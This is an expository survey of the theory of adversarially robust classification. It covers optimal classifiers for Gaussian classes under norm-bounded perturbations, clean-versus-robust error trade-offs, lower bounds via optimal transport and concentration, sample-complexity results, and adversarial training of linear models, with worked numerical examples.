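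The attacker chooses a vector z of norm at most ε, subtracts it from every + input and adds it to every − input. The two classes are then Gaussians with means y and −y, where y = μ − z is the remaining signal. The best classifier for these shifted classes has an error of Q(α), where α = √(yᵀΣ⁻¹y) is the length of the signal relative to the noise. The attacker can shift the classes this way without knowing the classifier, so every classifier has an adversarial error of at least Q(α). The best z for the attacker minimizes α.

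The linear classifier with weights w = Σ⁻¹y achieves the lower bound Q(α). For this classifier, the argument of Q in the Gaussian error formula is (w·μ − ε‖w‖_q)/√(wᵀΣw). The attacker's z maximises w·z within the budget, because if another allowed vector z′ gave a larger value, moving z slightly toward z′ would reduce α, which is already as small as possible. So w·z equals ε‖w‖_q, and the numerator is w·μ − w·z = w·y = α². The denominator is α, so the classifier's adversarial error is Q(α).

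The inequality for linear classifiers printed in the paper has the wrong sign in the argument of Q, which would turn an error of 8% into 92%. The derivation above uses the correct sign.

### An example with one strong and 900 weak coordinates

If Σ = I and the attack is measured in ℓ2, the best z points along μ. The remaining signal keeps its direction, so the same classifier is optimal for clean inputs and at every budget up to ‖μ‖₂. Its adversarial error is Q(‖μ‖₂ − ε). An ℓ∞ attacker instead moves every coordinate of the mean toward zero by up to ε, which removes the signal from coordinates whose mean is at most ε in absolute value.

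Suppose one coordinate has a mean of 1.5, 900 others have a mean of 0.1, and ε = 0.1. The best weights for clean inputs are w = μ. The average score of a + input is then 11.25, of which the weak coordinates contribute 9, and the standard deviation is 3.35, so the clean error is 0.04%. The attack lowers the average score by 0.1 × 91.5 = 9.15, to 2.1, and the adversarial error is 26.6%.

The best classifier under attack uses only the strong coordinate. The attacker can reduce that coordinate's mean to 1.4, so the adversarial error is Q(1.4), or 8.1%. By the theorem, no classifier of any kind has a lower adversarial error. But this classifier's clean error is Q(1.5), or 6.7%, because it ignores 900 coordinates that are informative without an attack. Linear classifiers that give the weak coordinates part of their ordinary weight fall between this classifier and the one that gives them full weight.

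| Weight on the weak coordinates, relative to w = μ | Clean error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (best under attack) | 6.7% | 8.1% |
| 20% | 0.6% | 9.7% |
| 50% | 0.07% | 16.1% |
| 100% (best on clean inputs) | 0.04% | 26.6% |

The trade-off between clean and adversarial error changes a lot as the weight increases. Raising the weight from 0% to 20% removes about nine-tenths of the clean error and adds only 1.6 percentage points of adversarial error. Raising it from 50% to 100% removes almost no clean error and adds 10 points of adversarial error.

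Bhagoji and colleagues trace the trade-off to a mismatch between the attacker's norm and the shape of the noise. An ℓ∞ attacker can erase all 900 weak coordinates with a budget of 0.1, while an ℓ2 attacker needs a budget of 3. Researchers call such coordinates non-robust features.

### Trade-offs when one class is more common

An ℓ2 attack can also force a trade-off between accuracy on clean inputs and accuracy under attack. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) worked out the best classifiers for two Gaussian classes with Σ = I whose frequencies may differ. If the classes are equally common, the best classifier on clean inputs is also the best under ℓ2 attack, but if one is more common, the attack moves the best boundary.

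Let t be an input's position along the line through the class means, with zero at the midpoint. The best classifier under attack answers + when

t > ln(p₋/p₊) / (2(‖μ‖₂ − ε)),

where p₊ and p₋ are the class shares and ε is less than ‖μ‖₂. As the budget grows, the threshold moves farther into the rarer class's side. The attacker threatens every input within ε of the boundary, and the move protects many inputs of the common class at the expense of a few of the rare class.

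In one of the paper's examples, 20% of inputs belong to class +, ‖μ‖₂ is 1 and ε is 0.5. The formulas give these errors:

| Classifier | Clean error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| Best on clean inputs (threshold 0.69) | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| Best under attack (threshold 1.39) | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Always answers − | 20% | 20% |

Under attack, the classifier that is best on clean inputs does worse than one that ignores its input.

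A more complicated classifier can't avoid this trade-off. Dobriban and colleagues showed that for any classifier on these data, some linear classifier is at least as good on both measures. Their proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality: among all regions with a given probability under a Gaussian distribution, a half-space gains the least probability when it expands by ε in every direction. The proof replaces the region where the original classifier outputs − with a half-space that has the same probability under class +. This half-space causes as many clean errors on that class and no more adversarial errors. The same replacement works for the region where the classifier outputs +. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the two half-spaces together cover the whole space. Trimming their overlap leaves a linear classifier with no more errors of either kind than the original.

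Dobriban and colleagues also argue that, in one dimension, a classifier must be nearly linear to be nearly optimal under attack. Their inequality compares the classifier's adversarial error with the lowest possible clean error, so it restricts the classifier's shape only if the two errors are close. Even the best classifier's adversarial error is usually higher than the lowest clean error.

Dohmatob remarks that the best clean classifier can be suboptimal under attack, and gives the example of two one-dimensional Gaussians with equal variance. For the equally common classes he considers, this happens only if the attack budget exceeds the distance from each mean to the boundary, in which case a classifier that assigns every input to the same class has lower adversarial error.

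### How far the boundary has to move

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, bounded the distance between the best classifier on clean inputs and the best one under attack, where both can have any shape. They assumed that the gap between the two class densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the clean classifier's boundary. Within any bounded region, the two classifiers then disagree only at points within a constant times √ε of that boundary, or a constant times ε if the boundary is smooth. The result holds for any norm, though what counts as smooth depends on the norm.

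An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was proportional to ε^(1/(d + 2)) in d dimensions. For d = 784 and ε = 0.01, that factor is 0.994, compared with 0.1 for the √ε in the new bound. The new bound still depends on dimension through its constant, which typically grows in proportion to d for smooth boundaries.

The example with 900 weak coordinates shows why the constant matters. At a budget of 0.01, the best weights under attack are only 2.3 degrees from the ordinary ones. At 0.1, where the weak coordinates get zero weight, the angle is 63 degrees. A small budget per coordinate can have a large combined effect across all 901 coordinates.

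Some earlier examples of the trade-off applied only to linear classifiers. Preetum Nakkiran, who studied one of them, suggested that accuracy suffers because the classifiers are too simple. Morris and colleagues present their bound as complementing that argument, since it shows that sufficiently flexible classifiers can be robust with a limited loss of accuracy. Flexibility helps when the ordinary boundary is curved. It can't help in the Gaussian examples, because the best classifier there is already linear.

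### If a few perturbations may succeed

Adversarial error counts an input as wrong even if only one perturbation in a trillion causes an error. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposed requiring robustness to most perturbations instead of all of them. An input then counts as wrong only if more than a chosen share of random perturbations cause an error.

With a 1% tolerance and perturbations drawn uniformly from the ℓ∞ budget, the trade-off in the 900-coordinate example nearly disappears. For the ordinary classifier, w = μ, the worst perturbation lowers the score by 9.15, while a random one changes it by about 0.19 because most of the coordinates' contributions cancel. 99% of perturbations lower the score by less than 0.46. The share of inputs that count as wrong falls from 26.6% to 0.06%, close to the clean error of 0.04%.

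This agrees with *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), which found that in high dimensions probabilistically robust classifiers can match the ordinary optimal classifier's performance on clean data. Robey and colleagues also developed a method for training such classifiers that needed considerably less computation than training against worst-case attacks. They tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and SVHN (photographed house numbers).

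The relaxed standard suits random disturbances such as sensor noise, but it offers little protection from an attacker who can compute the worst perturbation. The ordinary classifier in the example still fails on 26.6% of inputs under such an attack.

### Bounds that start from clean error

The isoperimetric inequality also leads to another type of bound, based on concentration of measure. In high dimensions, almost every point is close to any region of non-negligible probability. If a classifier makes some errors on clean inputs, the inputs it misclassifies form such a region.

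If a classifier misclassifies a fraction r of the inputs from a Gaussian class with Σ = I, its adversarial error on that class under ℓ2 perturbations of length up to ε is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(r) + ε). For r = 1%, the bound is 9% at ε = 1 and 50% at ε = 2.33. In 1,000 dimensions, the noise has a length of about 32, so a perturbation of length 2.33 is about 7% as long as the noise. The bound for random bit strings by Diochnos and colleagues has the same structure.

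If r is zero, the bound is zero too. The transport bound isn't computed from clean error, so it can be positive even for data that some classifier labels perfectly without an attacker. But because it describes the best possible classifier, a bound based on clean error may show that an imperfect classifier is vulnerable even where the transport bound is zero. Bhagoji and colleagues add that their transport bound applies at any budget, while the concentration bounds they compared it with become informative only above a critical budget.

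### More classes and other losses

With three or more classes, knowing which pairs of inputs an attacker can move to the same point isn't enough to determine the lowest error. Suppose a classifier outputs a probability for each class, and its error on an input is one minus the probability it gives the true class. If an attacker can move three inputs of different classes to one point, the probabilities there add up to 1, so the average error is at least 2/3. If the attacker can move any two of them to one point but not all three, the classifier can give each of the two classes probability 1/2 there, which lowers the average error to 1/2.

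Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, recorded all these possibilities in a conflict hypergraph, which links every group of inputs that can meet at one point. The hypergraph determines the lowest error on any finite dataset, but finding that error exactly takes too much computation in practice, so they also devised faster calculations that give a range for it. One way to reduce the computation is to ignore the larger groups. In the three-input example, considering only pairs gives a lower bound of 1/2 whether or not all three inputs can meet. A bound found this way is always valid but sometimes lower than the true minimum error.

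A third class can also change which classifier is best. Dobriban and colleagues considered three one-dimensional Gaussian classes of equal variance, with the middle class making up 30% of the inputs and the others 35% each. With variance 1, means of −2, 0 and 2, and a budget of 0.5, the best symmetric classifier that predicts all three classes has an adversarial error of about 40%. A classifier that never predicts the middle class has an error of about 35%, even though it misclassifies every input from that class. A small change in the problem can make the best classifier switch abruptly between these two kinds.

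*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* extends the calculation to losses such as cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. If an adversary can move two inputs from different classes to the same point, the best a classifier can do there is give each class a probability of 1/2, so the average cross-entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. Cross-entropy is always at least one minus the probability given to the true class, so the older bound of 0.5 still holds but is looser. With three such inputs, each from a different class, the cross-entropy bound is 1.10 and the older bound is 0.67. For a finite dataset, the general problem becomes a convex optimisation with finitely many variables, and its solution also provides an optimal robust classifier.

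### Three against seven

Bhagoji and colleagues computed their bound for the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. In each, they used classes 3 and 7, which are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They took 2,000 training images from each class and measured the distance between every pair of images from opposite classes. Two such images were in conflict if they were at most 2ε apart, and the researchers used standard software to find the largest matching.

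They compared the bound with the adversarial error of adversarially trained networks, which learn from training images that an attack has perturbed. Without an attack, the networks were 99.9% accurate on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 97% accurate on CIFAR-10. The researchers estimated adversarial error by using projected gradient descent on the same images that gave the bound.

Under ℓ2 attacks, every network's error exceeded the bound. The gap widened as the budget grew and was especially large for CIFAR-10. Training no longer converged above budgets of 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. Bhagoji and colleagues suspect that at these budgets the attack brings a large share of images close to the boundary. The measured errors are lower bounds on the networks' true errors, so the true gap may be larger.

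The bound was much less informative for ℓ∞ attacks. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which lets an attacker turn any image uniformly grey. On CIFAR-10, it was positive only above 0.2, although existing defences had worked only up to 0.1. The bound therefore doesn't rule out a classifier that withstands budgets between 0.1 and 0.2.

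### Why a finite sample gives a bound that is too low

The matching gives the exact minimum error for the 4,000 images, but a classifier in use has to classify other images. The minimum on a sample is, on average, no higher than the true minimum, because the classifier with the lowest true error has that same error on a sample on average, and some other classifier may fit that sample better.

In high dimensions, the bound computed from a sample can fall far below the true minimum. Suppose we draw 2,000 inputs per class from the example with 900 weak coordinates. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, two inputs conflict only if they differ by at most 0.2 in every coordinate. For a given pair, the chance of this is about 11% in one weak coordinate and below 1 in 10⁸⁵⁰ across all of them. The sample almost certainly contains no conflicts, so the computed bound is zero, while the true minimum is 8.1%. In ℓ2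 distance, inputs of opposite classes are typically 43 apart, and conflicts are rare below a budget of about 19, but the true minimum reaches 50% at a budget of 3.35.

Images have much less independent noise than these inputs, so the shortfall for images may be smaller. But a classifier can meet the bound by correctly classifying only the sampled images and the points near them, so the bound may be too low for new images. The gap in the "3 against 7" experiments could come partly from this and partly from training that misses better classifiers.

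Another difficulty is that, with a strict budget, tiny differences between a sample and the true distribution can change the lowest possible error a lot. Kim and Kwon (2026) give an example in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, with three inputs of different classes at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and an ℓ1 budget of 1. All three can move to (0, 0), so the lowest possible error is 2/3. If the input at (−1, 0) starts slightly farther to the left, it can no longer meet either of the others, and the lowest possible error falls to 1/3.

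To avoid such jumps, Kim and Kwon replace the strict budget with a penalty that increases smoothly with the distance an attacker moves an input. They prove that the minimum on a sample of n examples then fluctuates around its average by an amount proportional to 1/√n, under conditions that hold for most two-class problems with continuous distributions. That average may still differ from the true minimum. They also bound how much worse the classifier that is best on the sample performs on new data than the true optimum. When the data have d ≥ 3 dimensions, this bound shrinks only as n^(−1/d), so for 784 pixels, halving it takes 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many examples. The bound shrinks faster if the data effectively occupy fewer dimensions.

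## Adversarial error of linear classifiers learned from finite data

The best classifier for Gaussian data depends on the true class means and covariance. A learner has to estimate these from training examples, and an attacker can exploit the errors in the estimates.

### When one example is enough for low clean error

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares how many training examples a learner needs for low clean error and for low adversarial error. The data come from two equally common Gaussian classes with means θ and −θ. The vector θ has length √d, so a typical coordinate has a mean of about 1 in absolute value. Each coordinate has independent noise with standard deviation σ, which may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4).

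Their learner flips the sign of every training input from class −, then uses the average of all the inputs as the weights w. With n examples, w is θ plus noise with standard deviation σ/√n in each coordinate.

Suppose there are 160,000 coordinates, as many as the pixels in a 400 by 400 image. Let σ be 10, and let the coordinates of θ come from a standard normal distribution. After one example, the noise in w is ten times as large as the signal, but w·θ is about 160,000 because the noise mostly cancels in the sum. The standard deviation of the score is σ‖w‖₂, or about 40,200, so the clean error is Q(3.98), or 0.003%.

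The noise doesn't cancel in ‖w‖₁ because the norm adds up absolute values. The average absolute weight is 8.0, compared with 0.8 for θ. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.25, a fortieth of the noise in each coordinate, can therefore shift the score by about 321,000. This is twice the average score of a + input, and the adversarial error is above 99.99%.

More examples reduce the noise in the weights. The attack's effect is smaller than the signal when 0.8εσ/√n is below 1, so n must exceed 0.64ε²σ², which is four examples here. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for budgets between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼, the averaged-sample classifier has an adversarial error of at most 1% with high probability once n reaches a constant times ε²√d.

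The √d comes from σ², because they let the noise grow with the dimension, up to roughly the level at which one example still gives low clean error. At a fixed noise level, the number of examples needed to withstand the attack would hardly depend on the dimension, while the number needed for low clean error would fall as d grew. In both cases, the gap between the two numbers widens as d grows.

### What any learning rule needs

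To rule out the possibility that a better learning rule needs fewer examples, Schmidt and colleagues gave θ the standard normal distribution used above. The learner's best estimate of θ is then z, the averaged sample multiplied by n/(n + σ²). Given the training data, new + inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centered at z, and new − inputs follow one centered at −z.

If no coordinate of z exceeds ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract z from every + input and add it to every − input. The two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can get below 50% error. The same two perturbations work on every input and against every learning rule, so in this model attacks transfer between classifiers. By this argument, the adversarial error is nearly 50% whenever n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d.

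The log d appears because the largest of d coordinates must be below ε. In the example with 160,000 coordinates, a typical coordinate of z after one training example is about 0.1, but the largest is about 0.46. That exceeds the budget of 0.25, so the bound is practically zero even with so little data.

Bhagoji and colleagues removed this gap by calculating the lowest average error exactly. The best attack erases the coordinates of z below ε and reduces the others by ε, and the best learning rule uses what remains as its weights. At a budget of 0.25, the typical adversarial errors are:

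| Training examples | Averaged-sample classifier | Best learning rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | >99.99% | 42% |
| 2 | 99% | 21% |
| 4 | 55% | 1.4% |
| 6 | 6% | 0.03% |

Much of the averaged-sample classifier's error therefore comes from the learning rule. But even the best rule has an adversarial error of 42% after one example, although one example is enough for a clean error of 0.003%.

Bhagoji and colleagues write the required number of examples as proportional to β²d, where β = ε/σ is the budget in units of the noise. This is the same rate as ε²√d, despite the higher power of d, because β²d = ε²d/σ² and σ² is proportional to √d. In the example, β is 0.025, β²d is 100 and ε²√d is 25. The ratio of the last two stays at 4 in every dimension if σ remains half of d^(1/4).

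Several groups showed in 2019 that the additional examples don't all need labels. In the example, a classifier learned from one labelled input could label new inputs almost perfectly, and the learner could then average these newly labelled inputs.

These calculations assume independent noise of equal size in every coordinate. That assumption is false for images, where neighbouring pixels vary together. The comparison also assumes that one labelled example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, which is false for photographs.

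### Binary data and the limits of linear classifiers

The lower bound for Gaussian data applies to both linear and nonlinear classifiers. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which restricting the classifier to be linear makes a large difference. In this model, each coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches a fixed pattern for its class with probability ½ + τ. The two classes have opposite patterns.

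Suppose d is 10,000 and τ is 0.1, so each coordinate matches with probability 60%. If the weights are a single training example, negated when it comes from class −, a new + input has an average score of 400 with a standard deviation of 100. The clean error is again 0.003%. The ℓ1 norm of the weights is 10,000, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 is enough to raise the adversarial error to 50%. Learning the exact pattern raises the average score to 2,000, but the budget needed for 50% adversarial error rises only to 0.2.

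A nonlinear classifier can first round each coordinate to +1 or −1. This undoes every perturbation smaller than 1, so the classifier learned from one example keeps its error of 0.003% at budgets below 1. Schmidt and colleagues proved that linear classifiers need a number of examples at least proportional to ε²d/log d. At the budgets where linear classifiers can work, this bound is about √d, as in the Gaussian model.

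Rounding relies on the data being binary. Handwritten digits come close, since most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, but colour photographs don't.

### Estimation error when data are plentiful

A learner can't estimate an unknown covariance matrix from a single example. In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) treated both the mean and the covariance as unknown and asked how small a learner can make its excess risk, the difference between its adversarial error and the lowest possible adversarial error.

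They considered all pairs of Gaussian classes with the same lowest adversarial error, Q(r/2), where r/2 is the length of the signal that remains after the best attack, relative to the noise. For the best learning rule on the hardest of these distributions, a criterion called minimax, the excess risk is roughly proportional to

e^(−r²/8) · d/n.

For the lower bound, the attacker again moves the class means together. The learner's problem is then at least as hard as ordinary classification with the remaining signal, for which statisticians already knew the minimax rate.

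A simple rule reaches this rate, up to factors that matter less when r is large. It estimates the mean and covariance, then computes the optimal robust weights as if these estimates were exact. The weights are off by an amount proportional to √(d/n). Because the adversarial error is flat near its minimum, the excess risk scales with the square of this amount, which is proportional to d/n.

An attack makes the exponential factor larger. For an ℓ2 attack with Σ = I, ‖μ‖₂ = 3 and ε = 1, the remaining signal has length 2. The factor is then e^((9 − 4)/2), or about 12 times, what it is without an attack. (The paper's printed formula for this ratio has the sign reversed.)

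The averaged-sample classifier doesn't generally reach the minimum adversarial error, even with unlimited data, because its weights converge to μ, which is the best choice for clean inputs. Dan and colleagues simulated 50 coordinates with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. In one setting, the first coordinate had a mean of 1.1 and the other 49 had a mean of 0.1. The averaged-sample classifier's adversarial error approaches 19.9% in this setting, while the minimum is 15.9%. In simulations with up to 12,800 examples, its excess risk levelled off above zero, while the plug-in rule's excess risk kept falling.

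The plug-in rule works for any covariance matrix, so it can handle correlated pixels. But it needs more examples than dimensions to invert the estimated covariance, which means over 150,000 images for colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. It also requires each class to be Gaussian with the same covariance, and photographs of cats taken from different angles don't follow a single Gaussian distribution.

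### Bounds for any distribution

Some upper bounds assume nothing about the shape of the data, only that training and test inputs come independently from the same distribution. That assumption is usually reasonable for an image benchmark. Because these bounds assume so little, they may be far above the true error.

Many of these bounds use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Each of the n training inputs gets a label of +1 or −1 by a fair coin flip. A function's score is the average, over the inputs, of its output times the label. The Rademacher complexity is the highest score in the class, averaged over all the ways the coin flips could come out. If it is high, some function may fit the training data by luck.

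For losses between 0 and 1, with high probability, every classifier in the class has an expected adversarial loss no greater than the sum of its average adversarial loss on the training data, twice the complexity of the losses under attack, and a term proportional to 1/√n. If the loss can't change faster than the score, the complexity of the losses under attack is at most that of the scores under attack.

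#### The dimension term

An attack turns a linear classifier's product y(w·x) into y(w·x) − ε‖w‖_q, where ‖w‖_q is the dual norm. The second term is the same for every training example. When a learner multiplies it by the coin flips and averages, only the surplus of heads over tails matters, and this surplus is typically about √n out of n flips. The attack therefore adds at most

εV / (2√n)

to the complexity, where V is the largest dual norm of any weights in the class.

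Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, analysed ℓ∞ attacks on linear classifiers whose weights have an ℓs norm of at most W. The largest ℓ1 norm in this class is Wd^(1 − 1/s). For weights bounded in ℓ2 it is W√d, so the term that the attack adds to the complexity grows as the square root of the dimension. They proved that this growth is unavoidable by showing that the complexity under attack is at least the larger of the clean complexity and a constant times εWd^(1 − 1/s)/√n.

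If the learner instead bounds the ℓ1 norm of the weights by W, then V = W and the dimension disappears from the additional term. The same calculation works for other attacks if the learner bounds the weights in the norm dual to the attack's norm. For ℓ2 attacks, the usual ℓ2 bound on the weights is enough. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) refined the analysis to cover attacks in any ℓp norm.

With K classes, an attacker trying to replace class y with class y′ can change the difference between their scores by ε‖w_y′ − w_y‖₁. Yin and colleagues' upper bound for this case depends on the dimension in the same way, but is multiplied by factors that grow with K. In their experiments on MNIST, an ℓ1 penalty reduced the gap between training and test error under attack, and the gap grew with the number of input dimensions.

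#### How much the dimension term matters

The clean complexity can also grow as √d, so the √d in the adversarial term does not by itself show that robust learning is much harder than ordinary learning. For weights with an ℓ2 norm of at most W, the clean complexity is at most W/√n times the typical length of an input. If a typical pixel has a value of 0.5, an image has length 0.5√d. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 then adds at most a tenth of this bound, whatever the value of d. The adversarial term becomes important when perturbations are long compared with inputs.

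The VC dimension, another measure of complexity, is the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Yin and colleagues cite a result that the VC dimension of linear classifiers doesn't increase under attack. They remark that this result can't explain why robust learning is hard in practice.

Bounding the dual norm may also shift the difficulty into the training loss. *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, by Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, derives a bound under which adversarial learning needs the same order of examples as clean learning when the inputs and the dual norm of the weights are bounded. Their loss is zero only for a training example whose score has the right sign and is at least twice as large as any change the attacker could cause.

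This requirement can make the bound loose. In the earlier Gaussian example with 1,000 coordinates of mean 0.1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the average score is 10 and the attacker can change it by 5. Half of the inputs therefore incur some loss. The average loss is about 25%, so the bound stays above 25% regardless of the number of examples, while the adversarial error is 5.7%.

Their intermediate bound on complexity contains no factor of dimension for any norm. That is correct for ℓ2, but for inputs bounded in ℓ∞, the standard bound has an additional factor of √(2 ln 2d), or about 3.8 for an MNIST image. Images are bounded in ℓ∞ because pixel values have a maximum.

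### Adversarial training of a linear model

For a deep network, each step of adversarial training requires a search for strong perturbations. For a linear model, the attack has a closed form, so a learner can minimise

average of loss( y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖_q )

without generating any attacked inputs. Bertolace and colleagues show that a version of this problem for linear classifiers can be solved by linear programming.

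The dual norm thus acts as a penalty inside the loss. The hinge loss is 1 minus the product when this is positive and zero otherwise, so an attack adds ε‖w‖_q to the loss of every input whose product is already below 1. It adds nothing when the product is so far above 1 that no attack can bring it below. An ordinary penalty outside the loss would apply whether or not an attack could increase the loss of any training input.

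With enough data, this penalty makes training under an ℓ∞ attack drop the weak coordinates that the best Gaussian classifier ignores. A positive weight w_i on a coordinate with mean μ_i adds w_i(μ_i − ε) to the average attacked score, which lowers the score when μ_i < ε.

#### Learning to ignore noise

With limited data, a model trained this way may keep weight on coordinates that contain no signal. Wang, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Tail Geometry and Statistical Efficiency of Adversarial Ramp Fitting*, measured how much this harms performance on nearly low-rank Gaussian data, in which a few coordinates contain the signal and many others contain only low-variance noise. They used an ℓ2 attack and a ramp loss that falls from 1 to 0 as the attacked score rises from 0 to a chosen value. The best weights are zero on the noise coordinates.

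Wang and colleagues compared ramp training with the averaged-sample classifier. Suppose there is one signal coordinate, with mean 2 and noise of standard deviation 1, and the noise coordinates have standard deviation 0.15. With weights of length 1, an adversarial budget of 0.25 and a ramp that ends at 1, their formula gives the weights on the noise coordinates 28 times the variance they have in the averaged-sample classifier.

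This factor is the product of two effects. Only the 19% of training examples whose scores fall on the slope of the ramp influence the weights, which raises the variance by a factor of 5.4. The other factor, 5.2, comes from the loss being unusually flat in the direction of the noise coordinates. Moving weight onto them loses signal but also makes the score less variable, which partly compensates for the lost signal.

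The excess adversarial error is also 28 times as large, so ramp training needs 28 times as many examples to match averaging. But the excess is small in absolute terms. With 100 noise coordinates and 1,000 examples, the formulas give an excess of 0.02 percentage points over a minimum of 4.0%, compared with 0.0007 points for averaging.

The analysis holds the dimension fixed while the number of examples grows, and assumes that training finds the global minimum of a nonconvex loss. A wider ramp can reverse the comparison because it uses more of the data. The averaged-sample classifier does well here because its limit is also the optimal robust classifier for this model and an ℓ2 attack. Images have many directions of low variance, as the model assumes, but some of those directions may contain information about the class.

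### Exact predictions in high dimensions

The rates above leave out constants and often require many more examples than dimensions. Another approach lets the number of examples n and the dimension d grow at a fixed ratio. Theorists also keep the overall signal strength fixed so that the error doesn't vanish. For ℓ∞ attacks, they may need to shrink the budget in proportion to 1/√d, because an attack on more coordinates has a larger total effect.

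For Gaussian classes, the adversarial error depends on the weights only through w·μ, wᵀΣw and the dual norm. Each of these is a sum over many coordinates, so it settles at a predictable value as the dimension grows. The averaged-sample classifier with Σ = I and an ℓ2 attack is simple enough to calculate by hand. Its dot product with μ approaches ‖μ‖₂², and its squared length approaches ‖μ‖₂² + d/n. The adversarial error is therefore

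Q( ‖μ‖₂² / √(‖μ‖₂² + d/n) − ε ).

For ‖μ‖₂ = 2 and ε = 0.5, this gives:

| Examples per dimension | Clean error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.9% | 18.0% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 7.5% |
| Unlimited | 2.3% | 6.7% |

With one example for every four dimensions, estimation adds 11 percentage points to the adversarial error and 6 points to the clean error.

When the weights come from minimising a loss, the limiting values have no such simple formula, so theorists find them by solving a system of equations. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022) predicted the clean and adversarial accuracy of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian classes in this setting. Tanner and colleagues analysed the minimisers of convex losses in similar limits, and Vilucchio and colleagues studied the geometry of regularisation.

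#### Following training step by step

Such equations describe the weights at the end of training. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) predicted the whole course of training by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example. The theory covers ℓ2 attacks on two Gaussian classes, whose covariance matrices may differ but must share the same principal directions. Training uses each example once, and the number of examples is proportional to the dimension. As the dimension grows, the random path of the adversarial loss converges to the solution of a system of differential equations. Simulations of logistic regression confirmed this.

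Sabelli obtained the most detailed results for least squares, where the model predicts a number and pays the squared error. An attacker increases the absolute error |e| by ε‖w‖₂, so the average loss is that of (|e| + ε‖w‖₂)². If e is Gaussian with standard deviation s, minimising this is equivalent to ordinary least squares with a penalty λ‖w‖₂², where

λ = ε(ε + 0.8s/‖w‖₂) / (1 + 0.8ε‖w‖₂/s).

The penalty changes during training. At ε = 0.1, it is 0.083 when s equals ‖w‖₂ and 0.019 when s has fallen to a fifth of ‖w‖₂. Sabelli proved a related equivalence for gradient descent, in which both the penalty and the learning rate adapt.

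When a linear model can fit the data perfectly, ordinary gradient descent can approach the solution steadily with a constant learning rate, because the updates shrink to zero as the errors do. Under attack, no constant learning rate guarantees this, because the attacker causes an error on every example even when the unattacked predictions are perfect.

Most image classifiers train on each example many times, which violates these assumptions. Image classes also aren't Gaussian, so the formulas may not give the right constants for them.

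### Learning a boundary of unknown shape

Estimation can be much harder when the classifier can have any shape. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, assumed only that the probability of each class varies smoothly with the input and that few inputs have class probabilities close to 50–50. They measured excess risk relative to the lowest clean error, so their excess risk includes the unavoidable harm from the attack.

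Suppose that the class probability changes at most in proportion to distance, and that the share of inputs with a probability within t of ½ is at most proportional to t. Under an ℓ2 attack, the minimax excess risk is then of the order

n^(−2/(d + 2)) + ε.

The first term is the estimation error, which is the same with or without an attack. Halving it takes 64 times as many examples in 10 dimensions and 2³⁹³ times as many in 784 dimensions. For Gaussian classes, where the learner knows that the best boundary is flat, twice as many examples are enough.

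The second term is the error from inputs within reach of the boundary, and more data can't reduce it. It shrinks more slowly than ε when the class probabilities are rougher. If smoothness differs between directions, the roughest direction determines the second term, while an average over all directions determines the first.

In this result the two effects add, whereas in the model of Schmidt and colleagues a stronger attack multiplies the number of examples required. The results don't conflict, because Zhang and colleagues fix the dimension and ignore constants that may depend on it, while Schmidt and colleagues let the dimension grow. Schmidt and colleagues also allow long perturbations. In 160,000 dimensions, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.25 allows an ℓ2 length of 100.

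Zhang and colleagues also assume that the input density is nowhere close to zero on the unit cube. Images badly violate this assumption, since almost all combinations of pixel values look like static. Zhang and colleagues point to a 2024 paper by Dohmatob as a linear counterpart. That paper compares a learner with the most robust linear classifier rather than with the lowest clean error, and its bounds are minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors.

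### The gap between training and test error on images

Schmidt and colleagues tested whether deep networks also need more data to become robust. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified almost all the training images correctly, even under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack. On MNIST, the gap between training and test error under attack was small.

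They then trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On all three datasets, the networks needed significantly more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy on clean images. SVHN has over 600,000 training images, enough to see clean accuracy level off well before accuracy under attack did.

They also tested a prediction of the binary model by replacing the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer, which greatly reduced the number of images the network needed to become robust. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, such networks came close to the best robustness published at the time. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, as the theory suggests for data that aren't nearly binary.

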